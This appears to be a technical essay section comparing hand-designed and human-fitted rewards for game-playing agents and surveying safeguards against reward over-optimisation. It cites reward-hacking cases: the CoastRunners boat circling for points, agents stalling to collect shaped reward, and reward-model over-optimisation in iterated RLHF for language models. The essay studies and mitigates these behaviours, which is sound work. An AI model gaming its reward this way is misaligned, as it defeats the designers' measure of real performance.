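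The form of the reward largely determines what the agent can gain from an error in it. Suppose a designer replaced the three ratios in Generals.io with a model of human results and kept everything else the same. By the shaping theorem, the best policy would be the same with either potential, so the change would affect only how fast the agent learned and how far it got before training stopped. If the agent instead received the value of the hand-written potential on every turn, it could earn more reward by stalling in a good position than by winning, even though the formula would be just as readable.

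A fair comparison of learned and hand-designed rewards should therefore keep the form of the reward the same. The Suphx team did this by comparing the change in predicted placing with the change in points, and the version with predicted placing was stronger. None of the experiments with Dota 2, Generals.io, Go and Coup compared a hand-written reward with one fitted to human results. Suphx is a favourable case for a learned reward, since its model had only a few simple inputs.

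| | Written by hand | Fitted to human results |
|---|---|---|
| Source of errors | The designer's beliefs about good play | The habits and mistakes of the recorded players, and the model's own errors |
| Can a person read it? | Yes, although the terms can interact | Not directly; a designer has to test its predictions |
| Cost of data | No game records, but expert time and trial runs | Many finished games, preferably from the current version of the game |
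| Unusual positions | The same formula applies, whether or not it makes sense there | Predictions can be wrong in ways that are hard to foresee |
| Repair | Change a term and retrain the agent | Find or create suitable games, refit the model and retrain the agent |
| Ceiling on play | Set by the formula if it replaces the win signal | Set by the model if it replaces the win signal |

#### Errors and readability

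Castles in Generals.io show how the errors differ. The potential in the 2026 experiment had no term for castles. If both players have an army of 100 and one spends 45 units on a castle, that player's potential falls from 0 to −0.3. The castle produces one unit every other turn, so it takes about 90 turns to replace them. Anyone who reads the formula can see that it undervalues this investment at first.

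A reward model trained on human game results could learn when capturing a castle leads to wins. But good players avoid capturing one when an attack is coming, so the training data would contain few badly timed captures, and the model might overrate them. A designer could not see this error by inspecting the network's weights. A hand-written castle term can have the same flaw, because it rewards castles regardless of timing. The 2025 agent had such a term, and in one recorded game it started capturing castles while under attack, though Straka and Schmid do not attribute this to the reward.

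An agent can behave unexpectedly even when its reward is easy to read. The CoastRunners score was simple, but the researchers did not foresee that the agent would circle in a lagoon, hitting targets for points, instead of finishing the race.

#### Data and unusual positions

Human records can be less plentiful than they seem. Straka and Schmid began with 347,000 recorded games of Generals.io, but only 16,320 were left after they removed very long games, games from older versions and games without a highly rated player. They needed these games to train their imitation agent, while the three ratios in the potential required no records.

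Dota 2 would have been harder still. OpenAI Five played with only 17 of the 117 heroes. If people chose their heroes at random, all ten in a game would come from those 17 about once in 4.6 billion games. Real players have favourites, so the true share is higher, but a model trained on human results would have learned almost entirely from games that OpenAI Five could not play.

A hand-written rule such as a reward for gold can be applied to any combination of heroes, but it may be a poor guide for a combination that needs little gold.

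#### Repair

The team moved OpenAI Five to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against the world champions. The hand-written reward needed at most small changes to its weights for a new version. A model of human results would have kept predicting results under the old rules until enough people had played the new version.

However, a hand-designed reward is not always quick to fix. A designer can change a weight in seconds but may need a full training run to find out what the change does. With 21 terms, correcting one can also upset the balance of the others, as the negative reward for kills suggests. Refitting a learned model to new games adjusts all its predictions together, provided those games include the positions where it was wrong.

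#### The ceiling on play

A reward limits an agent's final strength only if it changes which policy is best. The Go program's reward probably did limit it, because even perfect play for the largest expected margin can win fewer games than play aimed only at winning. Shaping rewards with a potential doesn't change the best policy, whether the potential is learned or designed by hand.

Many rewards fall between these two cases. OpenAI Five's reward came with no guarantee that the policy that maximised it would also win most often. But the agent that beat the world champions had not reached the limit of what training on this reward could achieve. Berner and colleagues later trained a second agent from scratch with the final version of their set-up, and it won over 98% of its games against the first. They stopped training the second agent while it was still improving.

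## Ways to keep a learned reward tied to winning

A designer can base an agent's reward on a model's predicted results and still limit the harm from the model's errors. If the reward is potential-based and the agent is still rewarded for winning, the best play stays the same however wrong the model is. Other safeguards offer weaker guarantees or none, but some also work for other kinds of reward, and designers can combine them.

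### Fading out the learned reward

An agent needs extra rewards most at the start of training, when it hardly ever wins. A designer can begin with the extra reward and gradually hand over to the win signal. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, did this with hand-written rewards for simulated bodies that competed at sumo and penalty shoot-outs, among other contests. Let s_t be the extra reward at step t and R the reward for the result, which arrives at the last step, T. The agent receives

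r_t = α · s_t + (1 − α) · 1[t = T] · R

where 1[t = T] is 1 at the last step and 0 before it. The weight α falls to zero in a straight line, usually over 500 rounds of training. The extra reward was typically active for only 10–15% of a run.

Bansal and colleagues then matched these agents against others that kept the extra reward throughout, on top of the reward for winning. The agents whose extra reward faded won by a clear margin. When it did not fade, the sumo wrestlers learned only to stand up and move to the centre of the ring, and a penalty taker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

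If the learned reward is faded out during training, its weight has to reach zero well before training ends. *CompetEvo* (2024), which trained agents for two-player contests, generally ended its fade either halfway through training or in the last round. When the fade ends in the last round, the agent never trains on the win signal alone.

Even a small remaining weight α on the learned reward can give an agent a reason to delay winning. Suppose the agent can win at once from a position that the model rates at 0.9, or wait one step, collect the rating as reward, and then win. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, waiting gains 0.9α and loses 0.01(1 − α), so waiting is worth more until α falls below about 1.1%. If α fades evenly from 1 to 0 over 500 rounds, the agent would have a reason to stall until the last five or six, and would then have to unlearn a well-practised habit.

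Fading also removes useful guidance, though the loss is probably small late in training. In the Generals.io experiment by Straka and colleagues, the average lead from shaping was already shrinking on the second day of training.

### Staying close to human play

An outcome model is most reliable in positions like those in its records, so a designer can penalise the agent for playing differently from people. This requires a human policy π_H, a model that predicts people's moves. The agent then maximises

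E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r_t − λ · D_KL(π ‖ π_H) ) ]

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence in state s is

D_KL(π ‖ π_H) = Σ_a π(a|s) · log( π(a|s) / π_H(a|s) )

For each move, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability of playing it and people's, then averages over the agent's moves. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose people make a quiet move 999 times in 1,000 and give up their queen once. The sacrifice is a blunder, but the model rates it 0.405 higher than the quiet move. For a single decision, the policy that maximises the penalised reward is

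π(a|s) ∝ π_H(a|s) · exp(r(a) / λ)

The agent gives up its queen 77% of the time with λ = 0.05, 5% of the time with λ = 0.1, and less than 1% of the time with λ = 0.2.

The formula would give the same percentages if the sacrifice were a brilliant move that people usually miss. A strong penalty keeps the agent where the model is reliable, which also limits how far the agent can improve on human play.

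*Ripple* describes a Rocket League bot that Rolv trained on human replays. Replays do not record which buttons players pressed, so Rolv trained a network to infer them from the physics data. He applied it to about 37,000 hours of play by professionals and players in the top rank, and trained Ripple to imitate the inferred actions. Ripple then improved by playing against itself and its earlier versions, with a KL penalty for departing from the imitation policy. The weight of the penalty decays during training. In version 1.1, Rolv later made it rise and fall periodically, hoping to combine exploration with exploitation.

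A decaying penalty suits an agent that should eventually surpass people, as long as its reward remains sound. Ripple's rewards are hand-designed, and goals earn by far the most. If the reward came from a frozen model of human results, weakening the penalty would let the agent reach positions that the model misjudges.

Rolv does not report a version of Ripple without the penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown. In AlphaStar's tests, a similar penalty made the agent much stronger. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) added one to search in chess, Go, Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy. The resulting agents were more human-like than agents that only imitated humans, and closer to human experts in strength, so a moderate penalty still leaves room to improve on imitation.

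The order of the two policies in the formula also affects the penalty. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a study of simulated driving, uses D_KL(π_H ‖ π), which mainly penalises an agent for rarely doing what people do. In the example above, an agent that gives up its queen half the time would get a penalty of 0.7λ under this version and 2.8λ under the usual one.

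The driving study computes its penalty in the situations the agent reaches, not in the recorded ones. This restrains the agent wherever it goes, but in unfamiliar situations the human policy is extrapolating.

### Penalising unusual positions

Many small changes in an agent's moves can add up to a large departure from human play. Laidlaw and colleagues describe an agent that doses insulin for simulated patients with diabetes. Its proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Each dose was only slightly below the base policy's, but the patients' glucose levels went far outside the healthy range.

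The same can happen in a game. Suppose people attack on 50% of their moves and the agent on 60%. The KL divergence is only 0.02 per move. But over 100 moves, the agent attacks at least 60 times in more than half of its games, while people do so in about 3% of theirs.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in the states that the policies visit. Let μ_π(s, a) be the share of its time that policy π spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted. Their penalty is proportional to the square root of

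χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a) · [ μ_π(s, a) / μ_base(s, a) − 1 ]

The ratio is how many times more common a state-action pair is in the agent's play than in the base policy's. In practice, a second network estimates this ratio by learning to tell the two policies' play apart.

The researchers compared the penalties in several simulators. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

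| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic control | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, but the penalty on actions barely improved on the base policy in two of the three simulators. With the χ² penalty, the agent got most of the available improvement in traffic and glucose control, though only about a tenth of it in pandemic control.

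The researchers tried several penalty strengths and used the true reward to pick the best one, which produced these figures. Designers often cannot measure the true reward, but in a game they can count wins. None of the simulators was a competitive game.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in the base policy's play, and measure improvements over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

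true improvement ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

With r = 0.8 and a proxy improvement of 1, the bound is positive only while χ² is below about 2.8. A strong chess agent would soon pass this limit, because most of its middlegame positions would never have occurred in the records. The correlation is also measured step by step, and a win signal that is zero until the last move can correlate only weakly with a prediction made on every move. The theorem supports penalising unusual positions, but its guarantee is of little practical use to someone designing a chess agent.

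### Refitting the model on the agent's own games

A designer can also refit the outcome model on the agent's own games, so that the training data covers the positions the agent reaches. Nobody has to label these games by hand, because the rules determine who won.

Human value averages results over the different pairs of players who reached a position. When an agent plays only copies of itself, there is only one pair, so the average is the agent's own expected result. With enough recent games, the prediction for the careless queen sacrifice falls from 90.5% to 5.9%, the agent's actual result.

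Refitting also removes the confounding by skill. In the Rocket League example, the prediction no longer rises after a goal, because the teams are identical copies and neither is stronger. If the agent also plays earlier versions of itself, some confounding returns, because the newer version is usually stronger. The designer can reduce this by giving the model the versions being played as an input.

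The old human games can slow the model's learning from the agent's games. If the designer adds 1,000 of the agent's careless sacrifices to 1,000 sacrifices from human games, the average result is still 48%. With 9,000 of the agent's, it is 14%. The designer should drop the human games or mark them with an extra input.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found the opposite for language models. In each of four rounds, a large reward model standing in for people compared pairs of answers by the current policy. The researchers trained a small reward model on these comparisons and optimised the policy against it. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds in the training data worked best. The results differ because a comparison of two answers stays valid whichever policy wrote them, while the result of a game depends on who played on from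 the position.

The gap between the small model's scores and the large model's narrowed with each round. Strong optimisation pushed the large model's score below zero in the first round, but the score stayed positive in the fourth round when training restarted from the original policy. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most reliable choice, though it discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds. Policies that continued from the previous round could not recover once they had over-optimised. The nearest evidence from games is the Atari study, where persistent hacking appeared only with frozen reward models.

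Refitting on self-play games corrects the model's predictions but doesn't change the form of the reward, so an agent that receives an accurate rating at every step will still stall. The model also loses information about how people respond to moves, because the opponents in self-play are copies of the agent, and this is a drawback if the agent is meant to beat humans.

### Trusting the lowest of several estimates

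If no new games are available, a designer can fit several models to the records and reward the agent with the lowest of their predictions. The models usually agree where data are plentiful and differ where they have to extrapolate.

In the earlier example, the strange plans win 30% of the time, and a model's ratings of them have a standard deviation of 20 points. A single model rates about one such plan in 160 above 80%. If five models made independent errors, all five would rate the same plan above 80% in about one case in 100 billion.

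In practice, the models' errors overlap. Five models fitted to the same human games will all put the chance of winning after a queen sacrifice at about 90%, because that is the correct average for those games. Using the lowest estimate helps against bad extrapolation, but not against confounding or the difference between human play and the agent's. Models fitted to different groups of players might disagree more usefully, since weak players probably make more unsound sacrifices.

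*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested the idea on language models. When a program scored each of many answers by its lowest estimate and picked the one with the highest score, the researchers saw no over-optimisation. With reinforcement learning, using the lowest estimate reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. In the later experiments by Wolf and colleagues, taking the lowest estimate across the models from successive rounds worked much better with reward models of 160 million parameters than with 70 million.

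Besides requiring extra computation, this caution has two drawbacks in a game. First, the agent gets less reward for good play that people have rarely tried, because the models are likely to disagree about it. Second, the two players' rewards are no longer exact opposites. If two models give a player a 30% and a 90% chance of winning, the player receives the lower estimate, 0.3. The opponent's chances are 70% and 10%, so the opponent receives 0.1. Both players then have a reason to avoid positions on which the models disagree, whoever is winning.

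Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go beyond a handful of models. They consider every possible reward that has correlation r with the proxy in the base policy's play, and train the agent for the worst of them. Let E be the agent's average proxy reward, on a scale where the base policy's play has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent maximises

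r · E − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E²)

The first term gives partial credit for a higher proxy reward. The second penalises any departure from the base policy's play that the higher proxy reward does not account for. In five environments, the method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, as expected, since it optimises the worst case directly. The reward in states that the base policy never visits can be arbitrarily bad, so this approach also discourages new kinds of play.

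### Using the model to remove luck

A designer can also use the prediction outside the reward, where errors do less harm. For example, Rolv chooses starting positions for Ripple's practice games partly with a model that predicts the next goal, favouring moments just before the prediction changes sharply. If the model is wrong, Ripple practises less useful positions, but the rewards for playing them stay the same.

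大神's thesis uses an outcome model to measure the skill of mahjong players more precisely. It estimates how lucky a player was and subtracts this from the result. For each tile that a player draws, the luck is

V(h, a) − Σ_{a'} p(a'|h) · V(h, a')

where V(h, a) is the model's value after tile a arrives in situation h, and p(a'|h) is the known probability of each tile.

Suppose a player has a one-in-ten chance of a tile that takes the value to 0.9, and any other tile takes it to 0.3. The average is 0.36, so the good tile counts as 0.54 of luck and any other as −0.06. Over many draws these cancel:

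0.1 × 0.54 − 0.9 × 0.06 = 0

If the model wrongly valued the good tile at 0.2, the luck would be −0.09 or 0.01, which still averages zero. A bad model removes less noise, but it cannot bias the results towards any player in the long run.

大神 fitted V by minimising the variance of the corrected results. The correction covers drawn tiles, starting hands and the hidden bonus tiles that some winners reveal. Correcting for these cut the variance of players' placings by 45.5%, so the same precision takes 45.5% fewer games. With that reduction, about 3,100 games would have given the same precision as the 5,760 that Suphx played on Tenhou over four months.

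The same model could mislead an agent if it supplied the reward, because players choose their discards but not their draws. Suppose V is 0.1 too high whenever a player keeps a dangerous tile. An agent rewarded with V would gain 0.1 each time it kept one. But the error cancels in the luck formula, because it appears both in the value after the draw and in the average over all draws.

One measure in the thesis, the error rate, does judge players' choices using a model. It compares each discard with the one that a mahjong program rates highest, and averages the difference in estimated value. It separated Tenhou's rooms well, from 0.896 in the beginners' room to 0.410 in the top room. Within the top room, however, it matched players' actual placings much less closely than the luck-corrected results did. 大神 suggests that the program may be unable to tell apart players stronger than itself. An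 agent trained to lower its error rate would be learning to choose the discards that the program rates highly.

大神 subtracted luck from game results to evaluate players rather than to train an agent, but a designer could do the same with an agent's final reward.

Chess and Go have no tiles to correct for, but the thesis also describes AIVAT, a poker method that treats a player's moves as additional chance events when that player's policy is known. AIVAT reduced the number of games needed to evaluate the poker program DeepStack by a factor of 44. A designer knows the move probabilities of an agent in training, so a similar method could reduce the number of games needed to measure its win rate, even in chess.

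### Comparing predicted and actual wins

Whatever safeguards they choose, designers can run regular test games to check whether the gap between predicted and actual win rates is growing. The predictions should come from a fixed early point in each game, such as move 20, because predictions near the end almost always match the result.

The predicted and actual win rates may differ from the start, since the model predicts what would happen if people played on, so the designer should watch how the two rates change. If the predicted rate rises from 60% to 70% and the actual rate from 55% to 60%, the agent may be exploiting some of the model's errors, but it is still improving. If the predicted rate then reaches 80% while the actual rate drops to 55%, the agent is over-optimising, and the designer should stop training and go back to the version that won 60%.

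Small drops in win rate can be due to chance. Detecting a drop of 2 percentage points at two standard errors takes about 5,000 games at each check when the win rate is near 50%.

Averages can also hide the worst errors. Wolf and colleagues point out that averages miss differences among the highest rewards, which influence training most. When they compared the whole distributions of rewards, the small and large models diverged again under strong optimisation in every round. A game designer could separately check how often the agent wins from positions that the model rates above 90%.

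The test opponents should not be the ones the agent trains against. Bansal and colleagues found that agents trained for very long became good against particular opponents but did not generalise to others, such as agents trained from a different random start. Rolv tracks Ripple's progress through matches between its own versions, which may not reveal a weakness they all share. People, unrelated programs and agents from separate training runs make better test opponents.

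Even these opponents become less informative if the designer keeps using them to choose between versions. If 100 equally strong versions each play 1,000 test games, the best result will be about 4 percentage points too high by chance. The designer therefore needs a final set of games, ideally against opponents that played no part in the earlier checks.
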